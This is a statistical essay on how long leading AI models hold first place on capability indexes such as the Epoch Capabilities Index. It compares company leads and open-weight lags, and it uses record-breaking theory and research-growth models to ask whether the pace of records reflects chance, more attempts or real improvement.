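The ten completed company leads since February 2024 lasted an average of 98 days, twice the average for individual models, with a median of 78 days. Three of OpenAI's leads lasted about six or seven months, while no lead by Anthropic or Google lasted more than three months.

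OpenAI was in front for 81% of the days from GPT-4's release to Fable 5.2's, Anthropic for 16% and Google for 3%. OpenAI's share comes partly from how often it releases models. During its 216-day lead in 2025, it replaced its best model three times. A company that saves its improvements for one large release may spend more time behind, even if its research is just as advanced.

Company leads are also sensitive to the scores. If Gemini 3.1 Pro did lead for two weeks in February 2026, OpenAI's 180-day lead becomes two leads of 70 and 96 days. Doubts about a model's lead don't always affect its company's lead. The larger o1-preview came out on the same day as o1-mini and scored 0.7 points less, but OpenAI took first place that day whichever model was better.

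### Other rankings have other leaders

Fable 5.1's one-day lead is specific to the ECI. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published the day Astra came out, gave Astra 61 points on the company's Intelligence Index, another composite of many tests. Astra tied with GPT-5.6 Sol and was five points behind Fable 5.1. On that index, Fable 5.1's lead could have lasted as long as 68 days, until Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

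Part of the disagreement comes from the mix of tests. Lee reports that on Epoch AI's separate subject scores, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Artificial Analysis also had Fable 5.1 ahead on its index for coding agents, 70 to 67. An index that gave more weight to code than the ECI does could easily have kept Fable 5.1 in the overall lead.

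In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon behind them on 60 points. Five days later, Gemini 4 Carbon was first on Arena's text leaderboard.

Lead times on Arena are not directly comparable with those on the ECI. Arena ratings change as votes come in, so a model can gain or lose first place without a new release. New models also appear late. GPT-6 Astra joined the text leaderboard eight days after its release, so a lead as short as Fable 5.1's could end before either model appeared there. Measuring how long each model led would require dated copies of the leaderboard, because current ratings and release dates do not show which model was first on a past date.

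### How long do followers take to catch up?

A lead ends as soon as another model does better, but most developers take much longer to reach the same level. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, have been an average of four months and eight ECI points behind the best closed models since January 2026.

Four months is probably towards the low end. At the recent pace of about 16 points a year, eight points would take six months. Lags calculated directly from Epoch's July scores are also longer for recent models. The next table shows how long before the release of each of six Chinese models another model had first scored higher.

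| Model | Developer | Released | Score | First to score higher | Lag (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 139.71 | o1 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (update) | DeepSeek | 28 May 2025 | 142.00 | o1 | 162 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 6 November 2025 | 146.08 | o3 | 204 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 20 April 2026 | 151.41 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | 19 May 2026 | 153.19 | Gemini 3 Pro | 182 |
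| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June 2026 | 152.72 | Gemini 3 Pro | 210 |

All of these except Qwen3.7-Max are open-weight models. The 2026 models were five to seven months behind at release. DeepSeek-R1 was only about a month behind, but this was exceptional. When DeepSeek updated it in May 2025, the new version still scored slightly lower than o1, which was by then more than five months old.

The two DeepSeek models also show why the measured lag depends on the date. A follower's lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, and then it drops. Measuring only on release days gives lags near their shortest, so it underestimates the average over all days.

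Lags also differ by subject. Epoch AI estimates that, in cybersecurity, the best open-weight model in October 2026 scored about the same as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

A new model takes the lead every seven weeks, so a model that lags by several months is a few leaders behind. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the model nearly matched Gemini 3 Pro. By then, four newer models had led the ECI after Gemini 3 Pro according to the July scores, or five according to the later scores.

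## What gaps would chance alone produce?

Some records would be broken even if AI systems never improved. Scores vary between attempts, and the best of a hundred attempts is usually higher than the best of ten. We can use probability theory to predict how many records chance alone would produce and how far apart they would be. If records on a real benchmark fall much faster than predicted, something besides chance must be driving them.

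The classical theory assumes that every attempt is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution of scores, and that no two scores are equal.

### The 1/n law

Suppose a benchmark has received *n* attempts, with all the scores drawn from the same distribution. Each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the latest has a 1/*n* chance of setting a record. That chance is 50% for the second attempt, 10% for the tenth and 1% for the hundredth. The shape of the distribution makes no difference, because records depend only on how the scores rank.

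Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* ≈ ln *n* + 0.58

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which appears because the area under the curve 1/*x* from 1 to *n* is ln *n*. The sum exceeds this area by an amount that approaches about 0.577 as *n* grows. The expected number of records is 5.2 after 100 attempts, 7.5 after 1,000 and 14.4 after a million. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 2.3 records.

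The number of records also varies by luck. Krug explains in *Records in a changing world* that whether one attempt sets a record has no bearing on whether another does. For example, how the first 50 scores rank among themselves doesn't change the chance that attempt 100 will beat all 99 before it. This independence makes the spread easy to calculate, and for 100 attempts the standard deviation is about 1.9 records. According to Glick's *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards*, 100 attempts would produce ten or more records less than 5% of the time.

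Weather fits the theory well. Glick counted record highs and lows in 65 years of monthly rainfall in Vancouver, reading each series both forwards and backwards. The 48 counts averaged 4.77 records, close to the 4.76 that the theory predicts. The theory fits athletics badly because athletes have become faster and stronger over the decades. Even so, a new athletic record doesn't prove that performance has improved. *Evolution of athletic records* (2007) reports true improvements in only 20–50% of the world-record disciplines it analysed.

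AI benchmarks with short histories can be equally ambiguous. The average task in Yin and Wang's Papers with Code data has about 27 attempts, and chance alone would produce 3.9 records in that many, including the first. Four records on such a benchmark are therefore weak evidence of progress, although a rise in ordinary scores could still reveal it.

The records on the Epoch Capabilities Index are much harder to explain by luck. The index covers 264 models, and if their release order had nothing to do with their capability, about six would have taken the lead. By the end of June 2026, 18 had done so. The probability of 18 or more by chance alone is less than one in 10,000.

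### How long would the next record take?

After *n* attempts, the record survives another *w* attempts only if the best of all *n* + *w* is among the first *n*. Since the best is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance of waiting more than *w* further attempts is

*n* / (*n* + *w*).

This chance is 50% when *w* equals *n*, so the median wait is as long as the history so far. It is 10% when *w* is nine times *n*.

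| Attempts so far | Expected records so far | Median wait (attempts) | Wait with a 10% chance of being exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 10 | 90 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 100 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 1,000 | 9,000 |

After *n* attempts, the mean wait for the next record is infinite. The mean of any waiting time is the sum of the chances of waiting more than 0 attempts, more than 1, more than 2 and so on. Here that sum is *n* × (1/*n* + 1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + …), which grows without limit, as the expected number of records does. Very long waits are rare, but not rare enough to keep the mean finite. After 100 attempts, for example, there is a 1% chance of waiting more than 9,900 further attempts and a 0.1% chance of waiting more than 99,900. The average gap in real data is always finite, but under these assumptions it would tend to keep rising as the data grew.

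If attempt 1,000 sets a record, the previous record is about equally likely to have come at any earlier attempt, so on average it falls near attempt 500. But the expected time of the next record is infinite. Krug concludes that records of this kind can be predicted "only with hindsight".

The gaps also get longer quickly. Erdil and Sevilla prove that the number of attempts needed to reach each successive record grows by a factor of about 2.72 (the number *e*) in the long run. The median wait equals the number of attempts so far, which only doubles the total, but a few very long waits raise the average growth above that. If attempts arrived at a steady rate and the first gap lasted a week, the tenth would typically last about 150 years.

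### What if the number of attempts keeps growing?

More people may work on a benchmark each year, which shortens the time between records. In 1975 Yang modeled this for Olympic records. All attempts still come from the same distribution, but each period has *a* times as many as the one before. The chance that a period produces at least one record equals its share of all attempts so far, which approaches (*a* − 1)/*a*.

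Krug reports that Yang estimated *a* at about 1.08 for the four years between Games. That gives a 7.4% chance that a given event's record will be broken at each Games, or about once every 54 years. Olympic records fell far more often, so Yang concluded that population growth could not explain them.

If the total number of attempts doubles every year, there is a 50% chance of at least one record in any given year. The expected number of records is higher, at ln 2 or about 0.69, because some years have more than one. After *t* years the total *n* + *w* is 2ᵗ*n*, so the chance of no record, *n*/(*n* + *w*), is 1/2ᵗ. Gaps in calendar time therefore have an exponential distribution, with a median of one year and a mean of 1.44 years. The mean gap measured in attempts is still infinite. Later gaps contain more attempts, but researchers make them faster.

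For any steady growth, the expected number of records per year is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. This makes it possible to work backwards from an average gap to the growth that chance would require:

| Average gap | Records per year | Required yearly growth in total attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 17 months | 0.69 | 2-fold |
| 1 year | 1 | 2.7-fold |
| 6 months | 2 | 7.4-fold |
| 3 months | 4 | 55-fold |
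| 7 weeks | 7.45 | About 1,700-fold |

The last row matches the pace of the ECI since early 2024. Chance alone would be expected to produce all 16 lead changes from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro only if the total number of attempts grew about nine-million-fold over those 784 days. With only ten comparable models in February 2024, there would have to be about 90 million by April 2026.

The required growth is uncertain because small changes in the record rate affect it greatly. The count of sixteen changes might also have been high by chance. But even if the expected number were about nine, the lower end of the 95% range, attempts would have to grow about 70-fold a year. With GPT-4's long lead included, the required growth is still more than 200-fold a year.

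The index leaves out unreleased models and private test runs, but their number would have to grow just as fast to explain how often records are broken. More attempts of the same quality therefore can't plausibly explain the pace, and the systems must be improving.

### What if the attempts get better?

In the 1980s Ballerini and Resnick studied a model in which the whole distribution of scores moves up by a fixed amount *c* with each attempt. Individual scores still vary by luck, so an attempt can score lower than an earlier one. If the distribution has a finite mean, the chance of a record settles at a constant level instead of falling towards zero.

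How high that level is depends on how large the improvement is compared with the random variation. Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, gives an exact formula for scores with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. If *b* measures the spread of the scores, the chance that attempt *n* is a record is

(1 − *e*^(−*c*/*b*)) / (1 − *e*^(−*nc*/*b*)).

With no improvement, this reduces to 1/*n*. As *n* grows, the denominator approaches 1 and the chance settles at 1 − *e*^(−*c*/*b*).

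Suppose that each attempt improves the expected score by a tenth of *b*, or about 8% of a standard deviation, which is too little to notice by comparing two neighbouring attempts. The tenth attempt then has a 15% probability of being a record, compared with 10% if there were no improvement, so the early history looks much like chance. By the hundredth attempt, the probability is 9.5% instead of 1%. The expected number of records in 100 attempts rises from 5.2 to 12.3.

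Steady improvement can have the same effect on record dates as a growing number of attempts. The best of *m* draws from a Gumbel distribution with scale *b* behaves like a single draw with *b* × ln *m* points added. Raising every score by *c* points in each round therefore has the same effect on the records as multiplying the number of attempts by *e*^(*c*/*b*) in each round. Record dates and scores are not enough to tell the two apart without a count of the attempts or the scores of those that failed to set a record.

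In the Gumbel model, the average step between later records is roughly *b*, so the ECI's average step of 2.15 points suggests a spread of about that size. The index's observed gain of 16 points a year is then about 7.4 times *b*. To produce the same gain through more attempts alone, the number of attempts would have to grow about 1,700-fold a year. This isn't an independent test, since both calculations use the same record history, but nothing suggests that the number of models has grown even a thousandfold a year.

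### Records in economists' models of research

Economists have used the same mathematics to explain why much more research does not always produce many more inventions. In the United States, inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, although the number of researchers had grown greatly. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994) treats each idea as a draw from a fixed distribution of quality. In this model, each patent is a record, because an idea earns one only if it beats every earlier idea for the same product.

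Kortum shows that the rate of new patents is the current amount of research divided by the total of all past research. If research grows by 5% a year, this ratio settles at 5%, and the average product gets a new patent about every 20 years. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate at first, but the advantage disappears as past research accumulates. A constant flow of records therefore requires ever more research. The published version, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997), links this to productivity. The distribution affects the size of records but not their timing. With a Pareto distribution, which has a heavy upper tail, each record improves on the last by the same percentage on average, so a steady flow of patents produces steady growth.

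The assumption of a fixed distribution is the model's weak point when it is applied to technology. *Innovation as a search process*, a teaching note on Kortum's work, says that researchers learn from the state of the art and stop searching among obsolete ideas. In its alternative version, each record also raises the lowest quality that a new idea can have. If that minimum is always half the current best, and the chance of exceeding a given quality is inversely proportional to the square of that quality, each new idea has a one in four chance of setting a record, however advanced the technology is. A constant number of researchers can then keep setting records at a constant rate. This version is closer to how AI developers work, since a new model usually builds on methods that produced earlier ones.

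*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) keeps the distribution fixed but counts combinations of ingredients as attempts, since new ideas often combine old ones. *N* ingredients make 2ᴺ possible combinations, or recipes, so each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes. If researchers can evaluate all the new combinations, each doubling brings 0.69 expected records. A record every seven weeks would then take only about 11 new ingredients a year, which would multiply the number of recipes by about 2,000.

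This makes the thousandfold figure less absurd, but it changes what counts as an attempt. AI developers do not train and score a model for every possible combination of methods. Jones suggests that people may be able to discard most bad combinations quickly, as chess grandmasters do with bad moves. If so, each released model is the best result of a much larger search than the ones that produced earlier models. Its expected score is therefore higher, which means the systems are still improving if each release counts as one attempt.

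Jones's main model also has the number of ingredients growing exponentially, so records become more frequent over time. Erdil and Sevilla describe the model as producing a constant time between records, but that would require the same number of new ingredients each year.

Patents now look more like Jones's version than Kortum's. The US patent office granted about 390,000 in 2019, including 186,000 to inventors in the United States. Changes in patent law may account for part of the increase, but Jones also cites a text-based measure of "breakthrough" patents that rose more than 20-fold over about a century, though it changed little between 1950 and 1980. A breakthrough patent is only roughly equivalent to a record score.

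### Can a random-draw model fit any history?

Erdil and Sevilla reject the simplest version of the model because gaps on real benchmarks are roughly constant or grow slowly, instead of growing by a factor of 2.72 each time. They also object to fixing the model by letting the rate of attempts vary. Anyone who can choose both the rate and the distribution after seeing the data can reproduce any series of records, so the model explains very little. They can attribute a burst of records to a burst of attempts and a long gap to a lack of attempts, then choose the upper tail of the distribution to match the size of every improvement.

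The objection is correct when only the dates and scores of records are known, but much weaker when there is separate evidence about the number of attempts. Yang estimated population growth without using Olympic records, and the model failed because that growth was too small. The thousandfold calculation is a similar test, comparing how fast attempts would have to grow with what is known about the number of models.

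When every attempt is counted, the rate is fixed. Chance alone should then produce about ln *n* + 0.58 records in *n* attempts, whatever the distribution of results, and the records should be independent of one another. Yin and Wang tested these predictions in nine fields, including AI benchmarks, and both failed. Records accumulated faster than the logarithm of the number of attempts but more slowly than the number itself, and long waits for a record tended to follow other long waits. They propose instead a model that mixes radical and incremental attempts.

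## What pattern do the gaps follow?

Records tend to come in bursts when the gaps between them are measured in attempts, with several close together and then a long stretch without any. The gaps on AI benchmarks look much more even in months. The same benchmark can show both patterns because the number of attempts per month changes.

The main evidence for bursts comes from Yin and Wang, who compared AI benchmarks with eight other collections of scored attempts:

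| Field | Source | Tasks | Attempts | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting materials | Reaxys | 33 | 38,576 | 1,169 |
| Protein structures | Protein Data Bank | 3,644 | 143,343 | 39 |
| AI benchmarks | Papers with Code | 385 | 10,439 | 27 |
| Computational biomedicine | DREAM Challenges | 70 | 15,529 | 222 |
| Data science | Kaggle | 2,067 | 5,792,702 | 2,802 |
| Data science | TopCoder | 414 | 188,807 | 456 |
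| Hard computing problems | Matlab contests | 19 | 45,914 | 2,417 |
| Motor racing | Formula 1 | 41 | 589,081 | 14,368 |
| Wheel-building experiments | Laboratory studies | 56 | 1,400 | 25 |

Of the 6.8 million attempts, 85% come from Kaggle and only 0.15% from AI benchmarks. The AI histories are also among the shortest, so the evidence that AI benchmarks follow the general pattern depends on many short series.

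### Three regularities

**The waits are heavy-tailed.** If *Wₙ* is the number of attempts from attempt *n* to the next record, Yin and Wang find that long waits roughly follow a power law:

P(*Wₙ* = *w*) ∝ *w*^(−γ), with γ between 2 and 3.

A wait ten times as long is therefore 100 to 1,000 times less likely. Under an exponential distribution, the likelihood would fall faster. If each attempt had a fixed 10% chance of setting a record, a wait of 100 attempts would be about 13,000 times less likely than a wait of ten. After dividing the waits by their average, the researchers got similar curves in all nine fields.

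If each attempt had a fixed chance of breaking the record, the number of attempts since the current record was set, as a share of all attempts so far, would shrink towards zero as the history grew. In the data, this share stayed nearly constant. That rules out a fixed chance, but not random draws from an unchanging distribution, under which the latest record is on average half as old as the whole history.

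In all nine fields, the number of records grows faster than ln *n* but more slowly than *n*, where *n* is the number of attempts. Random draws would give about ln *n* records, and a fixed chance of breaking the record on each attempt would give a number proportional to *n*.

Yin and Wang find that *Qₙ*, the number of attempts since the last record, is positively correlated with *Wₙ* in every field, so a record that has already stood for a long time will probably stand for longer than a recent one. If attempts were random draws, or had a fixed chance of success, a record's age would not help predict how much longer it would stand.

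This correlation makes the number of records vary more between tasks. If records were independent events, the variance of the count could not exceed its mean, so tasks averaging 20 records would have a standard deviation of at most 4.5. In the data, the variance grows roughly with the square of the mean, so the standard deviation stays at about the same percentage of the mean. A longer history therefore does little to even out the differences between tasks.

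### Redraws and refinements

Yin and Wang explain the three regularities with a model that has two kinds of attempt. In the model, a solution has a very large number of components, each scored between 0 and 1, and its overall score is a weighted sum of the component scores.

With probability *pᵣ*, an attempt is radical and redraws every component at random. Otherwise, with probability *pᵢ* = 1 − *pᵣ*, it is incremental and redraws one component of the current best solution, leaving the rest unchanged. If the new version is better, the attempt sets a record, and the next incremental attempt redraws a different component. If it is worse, the next incremental attempt redraws the same component again.

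Suppose the component has a score of *x*. A redraw fails to beat it with probability *x*, so *t* redraws in a row fail with probability *xᵗ*. Averaged over all values of *x* from 0 to 1, that is

P(more than *t* redraws needed) = 1/(*t* + 1).

Half of all fresh components improve at the first try, but 1% need more than 99 tries, and 0.1% need more than 999. This variation causes the bursts. Several easy components in a row produce a series of records, and then a component that already has an excellent score delays the next one.

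The same formula gives the number of records. The average gap is infinite in principle, but no gap inside a history of *n* attempts can be longer than *n*. Adding up the probabilities to that point gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, or about ln *n*. If gaps average about ln *n* attempts, then *n* attempts contain about *n*/ln *n* of them. Radical attempts add records at the slow rate of random draws, so the total is approximately

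*pᵢ* × *n*/ln *n* + (1 − *pᵢ*) × ln *n*.

For long histories nearly all the records come from refinements:

| Attempts | Records from redraws alone | Records from refinements alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | About 22 |
| 1,000 | 7 | About 145 |
| 10,000 | 10 | About 1,090 |

### Why the mix hardly matters in the long run

The model has one adjustable number, the share of radical attempts, and Yin and Wang emphasise that it cancels out of the main results. Take the chance that no radical attempt breaks the record during the next *w* attempts. By attempt *n* there have been about *pᵣn* radical attempts, and the next *w* attempts will include about *pᵣw* more. The chance that the best of them all is among the earlier ones is *pᵣn*/(*pᵣn* + *pᵣw*), which is just *n*/(*n* + *w*). If radical attempts are rarer, there are fewer new ones, but there are also fewer old ones to beat. The same cancellation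 happens for refinements of the current component, which gives

P(*Wₙ* ≥ *w*) ≈ *n*/(*n* + *w*) × *Qₙ*/(*Qₙ* + *w*).

The second factor produces the correlation between past and future waits. Suppose a benchmark has had 1,000 attempts and its record was set 20 attempts ago. Under the model, the record has roughly even odds of surviving another 20 attempts, whereas with random draws it would have even odds of surviving another 1,000.

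The share of refinements changes the number of records but not the growth law. A long history with 90% refinements has about nine times as many records as one with 10%. The growth law returns to ln *n* only when there are no refinements.

The mix of refinements and redraws also matters in short histories. The AI tasks average 27 attempts, in which refinements alone would produce about 8.4 records and redraws alone about 3.9. The model's power law is supposed to appear for gaps much longer than ln *n* and much shorter than *n*. When *n* is 27, ln *n* is 3.3, which leaves a narrow range.

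The slope of −2 also depends on an inaccurate shortcut. Yin and Wang replace the time since the last record with a single typical value, ln *n*, which is about nine after 10,000 attempts. But in a history of refinements alone, the average time since the last record is about 1,100 attempts, because a few components are so hard to improve. With the shortcut, the chance of waiting more than 100 further attempts is 8%. Averaged over all the possible ages of the record, it is nearly half. The slope is then closer to −1 for waits much shorter than the history, and steepens to between −2 and −3 only for waits about as long as the history or longer. The *n*/ln *n* law does not depend on this shortcut.

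### How firm is the power law?

Power laws are hard to establish. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and researchers have often treated a roughly straight line as proof of one. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, tested the usual method of fitting such a line to a histogram. They generated 10,000 numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, but the fitted lines gave exponents between 1.2 and 1.5.

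Clauset and colleagues recommend estimating the exponent by maximum likelihood, checking whether a power law could plausibly have produced the data, and then comparing it with alternatives such as the log-normal distribution. When they applied these methods to 24 datasets that others had linked to power laws, some were consistent with a power law and others were not. Yin and Wang acknowledge the difficulty of identifying a power law, and they also cite evidence that the age of the latest record is a nearly constant share of the time elapsed. Random draws would also keep that share constant, so this evidence supports long waits in general more than any particular exponent.

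The waits have a heavier tail than the gaps because each gap is counted as one wait of every length up to its own. The number of waits of length *w* is therefore the number of gaps at least *w* long. If the gaps follow a power law with exponent α, the number of gaps at least *w* long falls with exponent α − 1, and so does the number of waits. *Waiting-time paradox in 1922* (Masuda and Hiraoka, 2020) derives the same result for passengers who reach a bus stop at random times.

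Waits with an exponent between 2 and 3 would then correspond to gaps with an exponent between 3 and 4. A power law has a finite mean only if its exponent is above 2 and a finite variance only if it is above 3, so both would have a finite mean, but only the gaps would have a finite variance. However, the conversion assumes that gaps have the same distribution throughout a benchmark's history, and they probably get longer.

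The same process can give different exponents depending on how the gaps are counted. For random draws, the chance of a wait of *w* after a given number of attempts eventually falls as 1/*w*². But if all the completed gaps in a long history go into one histogram, the number of gaps of length *w* falls only as 1/*w*, as *Record-Breaking Avalanches in Driven Threshold Systems* (2013) notes. Exponents from different studies can therefore be compared only if the studies counted gaps in the same way.

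Counting overlapping waits also overstates the amount of data. The 100 waits inside a gap of 100 attempts all end with the same record, so they are closer to one observation than to a hundred.

### Could a mixture of tasks look the same?

Twenty-seven attempts at a single AI task are too few to show a power law, so the curve for AI must combine many tasks. Some benchmarks are much easier to improve on than others, and combining them can create a heavy tail even if no single benchmark has one.

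A mixture of a few exponential distributions can closely resemble a power law. Okada, Yamanishi and Masuda (2019) studied this effect in records of human activity in *Long-tailed distributions of inter-event times as mixtures of exponential distributions*. In many of their datasets, the best mixture had no more than three components and fitted about as well as a power law.

Mixing tasks can also create the correlation between past and future waits. Suppose half the benchmarks have a one in four chance of a record at every attempt and the other half have a one in 20 chance. On each benchmark, the chance of a new record does not depend on the age of the current one. When the two groups are pooled, a benchmark that has just had a record is probably a fast one, and the average wait for the next record is 6.7 attempts. If the record is ten attempts old, the benchmark is probably slow, and the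 average further wait is 15 attempts. Yin and Wang divide both waits by averages, but if these are averages across tasks, as their notation suggests, this would not remove the effect. Mixing tasks can also produce the large variance in the number of records, since fast tasks have more of them.

However, a mixture of constant rates can't explain why records accumulate more slowly than attempts. For that, something must become harder within each task.

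Other models can explain the record count without distinguishing radical from incremental attempts. Krug considers random draws whose spread increases over time, as it might if researchers tried increasingly varied methods. Depending on the shape of the distribution, the number of records can grow as (ln *n*)² or as the square root of *n*, both faster than ln *n* and slower than *n*. But in his preliminary simulations, the number of records varied less than it would if records were independent, which is the opposite of what Yin and Wang found.

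The correlation is therefore the pattern that would best distinguish between the explanations, if it exists within individual tasks. The long histories from Kaggle and Formula 1 are better suited to checking this than the AI data.

Papers with Code has its own bias because it archives published results. Kaggle logs a submission even if it scores badly, but a researcher whose method falls well short of the record may never publish it. Suppose the archive includes every record on a benchmark but only a tenth of the attempts. An average task, with 27 attempts listed, would then have had 270, and chance alone would give 6.2 records instead of 3.9. Records would seem to accumulate faster than chance allows even if they did not. This bias can't explain the similar results from sites that log every submission, but it weakens the evidence for AI benchmarks in particular.

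### The same records on the calendar

Erdil and Sevilla's finding that calendar gaps are constant or lengthen slowly also rests on Papers with Code. They judged this by looking at the record histories, without a statistical test. Looking is a reasonable way to rule out gaps that nearly triple each time, but it is much less useful for telling constant gaps from moderately bursty ones, especially in histories of at most 14 records.

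*On the Records* (Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues, 2017) tested calendar gaps in 171 series of records from sports, games, biology and technology. The tests rejected an exponential distribution for about 35% of the series. For the rest, the failure to reject it is only weak evidence that the gaps were exponential, because the series averaged just 31 records each. The tests also left out the open gap at the end of each series, and the researchers wrote the paper in 72 hours as an experiment in fast science. Still, the results suggest that strongly irregular calendar gaps are common but not universal.

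The two clocks are related by a simple equation:

months per record = attempts per record / attempts per month

If records take more attempts to break but attempts arrive faster in the same proportion, the calendar gap doesn't change. Here is an invented benchmark on which the number of attempts grows by 50% a year:

| Year | Attempts | Attempts per record | Records | Months per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
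| 1 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 18 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 27 | 9 | 3 | 4 |

On the attempt clock, progress has become more than twice as hard. On the calendar nothing has happened.

If records come from random draws, the total number of attempts has to grow exponentially to keep calendar gaps constant. Under Yin and Wang's model, attempts can grow much more slowly, because the average number of attempts between records grows only with ln *n*. At a steady rate of attempts, calendar gaps would then lengthen by 40–50% between the 100th attempt and the 1,000th, which fits Erdil and Sevilla's description of slow lengthening. Raising the monthly number of attempts by 40–50% over the same stretch would keep the gaps constant.

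Exponential growth in attempts would shorten the gaps. Suppose all attempts are refinements and the total doubles every year, from 25 to 50 and then to 100. The model gives about five new records in the first of these years and nine in the next, so the average gap would fall from about ten weeks to six. If attempts on a typical benchmark doubled every year, constant or lengthening gaps would count against the model, or at least against its *n*/ln *n* law for AI. But interest in a single benchmark often fades, so the growth of AI research as a whole is a poor guide to the number of attempts on any one test.

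Measuring gaps in days rather than attempts can also create or hide bursts. Forty papers might appear in the week of a conference deadline without breaking the record, which adds forty attempts to the gap but only a week. When researchers ignore a benchmark for a year and then return to it, the gap is long in days but short in attempts.

Studies of human activity suggest how much such changes matter. The times between a person's e-mails can appear to follow a power law, with short gaps during active periods and very long ones between them. *A Poissonian explanation for heavy-tails in e-mail communication* (2009) tested two models on the e-mails of 394 users. It rejected a power law with a cut-off for 344 users, but rejected for only one user a model of random events whose rate changes over time. *Relative clock demonstrates the endogenous heterogeneity of human dynamics* (2011) measures time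 by the number of events in the whole system instead of in hours. This removes heavy tails caused by changes in overall activity and leaves those caused by the individual's own behaviour.

Yin and Wang measure the gaps between benchmark records in attempts rather than time, so a surge or lull in submissions can't by itself produce the long waits they found. A change in the quality of attempts still could, for example if a new method makes a dozen records easy and then stops producing improvements.

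### What data would settle it?

The most useful data would be a log of every attempt on a few dozen long-lived benchmarks, including those that failed, with the score, date and submitter of each. Researchers could then measure both kinds of gap on the same benchmark. If the average number of attempts per record rises with ln *n*, it should be less than twice as high after 1,000 attempts as after 100, whereas with random draws it would be ten times as high.

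The analysis should include both completed gaps and waits from every attempt, and treat the gap still open when the data end as a minimum length. To check whether bursts come from mixing fast and slow benchmarks, it should test whether successive gaps within each benchmark are correlated and compare the fits of a power law and a mixture of exponentials.

Some of this can already be done with existing data. Kaggle's logs are complete, but its competitions are short and have fixed deadlines, which may affect when people submit. The dates in the Papers with Code archive could at least be used to check whether attempts per month on each benchmark rose at the same rate as attempts per record. Neither Yin and Wang nor Erdil and Sevilla report that comparison.

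### Are the recent ECI leads bursty?

Recent leads on the Epoch Capabilities Index have been fairly regular in length. By the dates and scores in Epoch AI's July data, the 12 leads from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, which began in June 2024, to GPT-5.4 Pro's, which ended in April 2026, lasted 84, 96, 98, 22, 55, 58, 61, 42, 23, 56, 28 and 49 days. The mean is 56 days and the standard deviation is 25.

A common measure of burstiness compares the standard deviation with the mean. It is −1 if all gaps are equal, 0 if events happen at random at a constant rate, and close to 1 if they are extremely bursty. With few events, however, the measure can't get near 1. For 12 gaps its maximum is about 0.54. Kim and Jo (2016), in *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences*, correct for this with the formula

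*A* = (√(*n* + 1) × *r* − √(*n* − 1)) / ((√(*n* + 1) − 2) × *r* + √(*n* − 1)),

where *n* is the number of gaps and *r* is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

For the 12 leads, *r* is 0.45 and *A* is −0.42, which is about two-fifths of the way from random to perfectly regular. If new leaders arrived at random at a constant rate, the leads would be this even only about 1% of the time.

Including GPT-4's 352-day lead raises the measure to about 0.1, which is slightly bursty. Whether the series looks regular or bursty therefore depends on one model, and leaving that model out is a choice made after seeing the data. That may be sensible if competition after early 2024 was fundamentally different, but the leads alone can't show that.

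If the lead changed at regular intervals, that would not contradict Yin and Wang, because these gaps are measured in calendar time and their regularities concern attempts. Companies release major models every few months, which probably makes the gaps more even. The number of leaders fits Yin and Wang's general pattern. Epoch AI's analysis covers 168 models released since the start of 2023, and 18 of them took the lead. That is between the number expected by chance, about six, and *n*/ln *n*, which is 33. But many of the 168 are small, cheap models that were never meant to take the lead, so they are not attempts in the same sense as Kaggle submissions.

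The 12 leads are also too few to test for correlation. Longer leads tended to follow longer ones, with a correlation of 0.29 between each lead and the next, but with only 11 pairs, the correlation would have to be above 0.6 to be statistically significant.

The exponent of a power law is even harder to estimate. For 18 leads and an estimated exponent of 2.5, the standard formula in Clauset and colleagues gives a 95% range of about 1.8 to 3.2, even if all 18 belong to the power-law tail. Some exponents in that range imply an infinite mean, and others imply a finite variance. Narrowing the range to 0.2 on either side would take about 225 leads, or 30 years at one lead every seven weeks.

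## How many records are noise or selection?

A published score is an estimate, so a system can set a record without being better than the previous record holder. Nobody has counted how many records were set this way. The share depends on how large the differences between systems are compared with the error in their scores, and on how many results developers leave unpublished.

Suppose ten developers submit equally good systems to a new benchmark, and each score has a standard error of one point, which is about the error on a 900-question test when systems get 90% right. By the 1/*n* law, the ten scores will produce 2.9 records on average, including the first. The top-scoring system will look about 1.5 points better than it is. Noise alone will therefore put roughly two improvements of about 0.8 points each on the leaderboard.

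In this example, the systems are equally good, so noise adds records and creates gaps where there should be a single unbroken record. When systems improve steadily, noise can instead hide records and make gaps longer. If each of the ten systems is truly half a point better than the one before, exact scores would give ten records. With a standard error of one point, the Gumbel formula gives only 5.6, because some of the better systems score below an earlier system with a lucky score.

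Running a model on the same test many times averages out the randomness in its answers, but not the error that comes from which questions the test contains. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In one case, 16 runs gave a mean of 55%, plus or minus three points. Another evaluator had published a different score, which Epoch AI attributes to differences in how the two ran the test.

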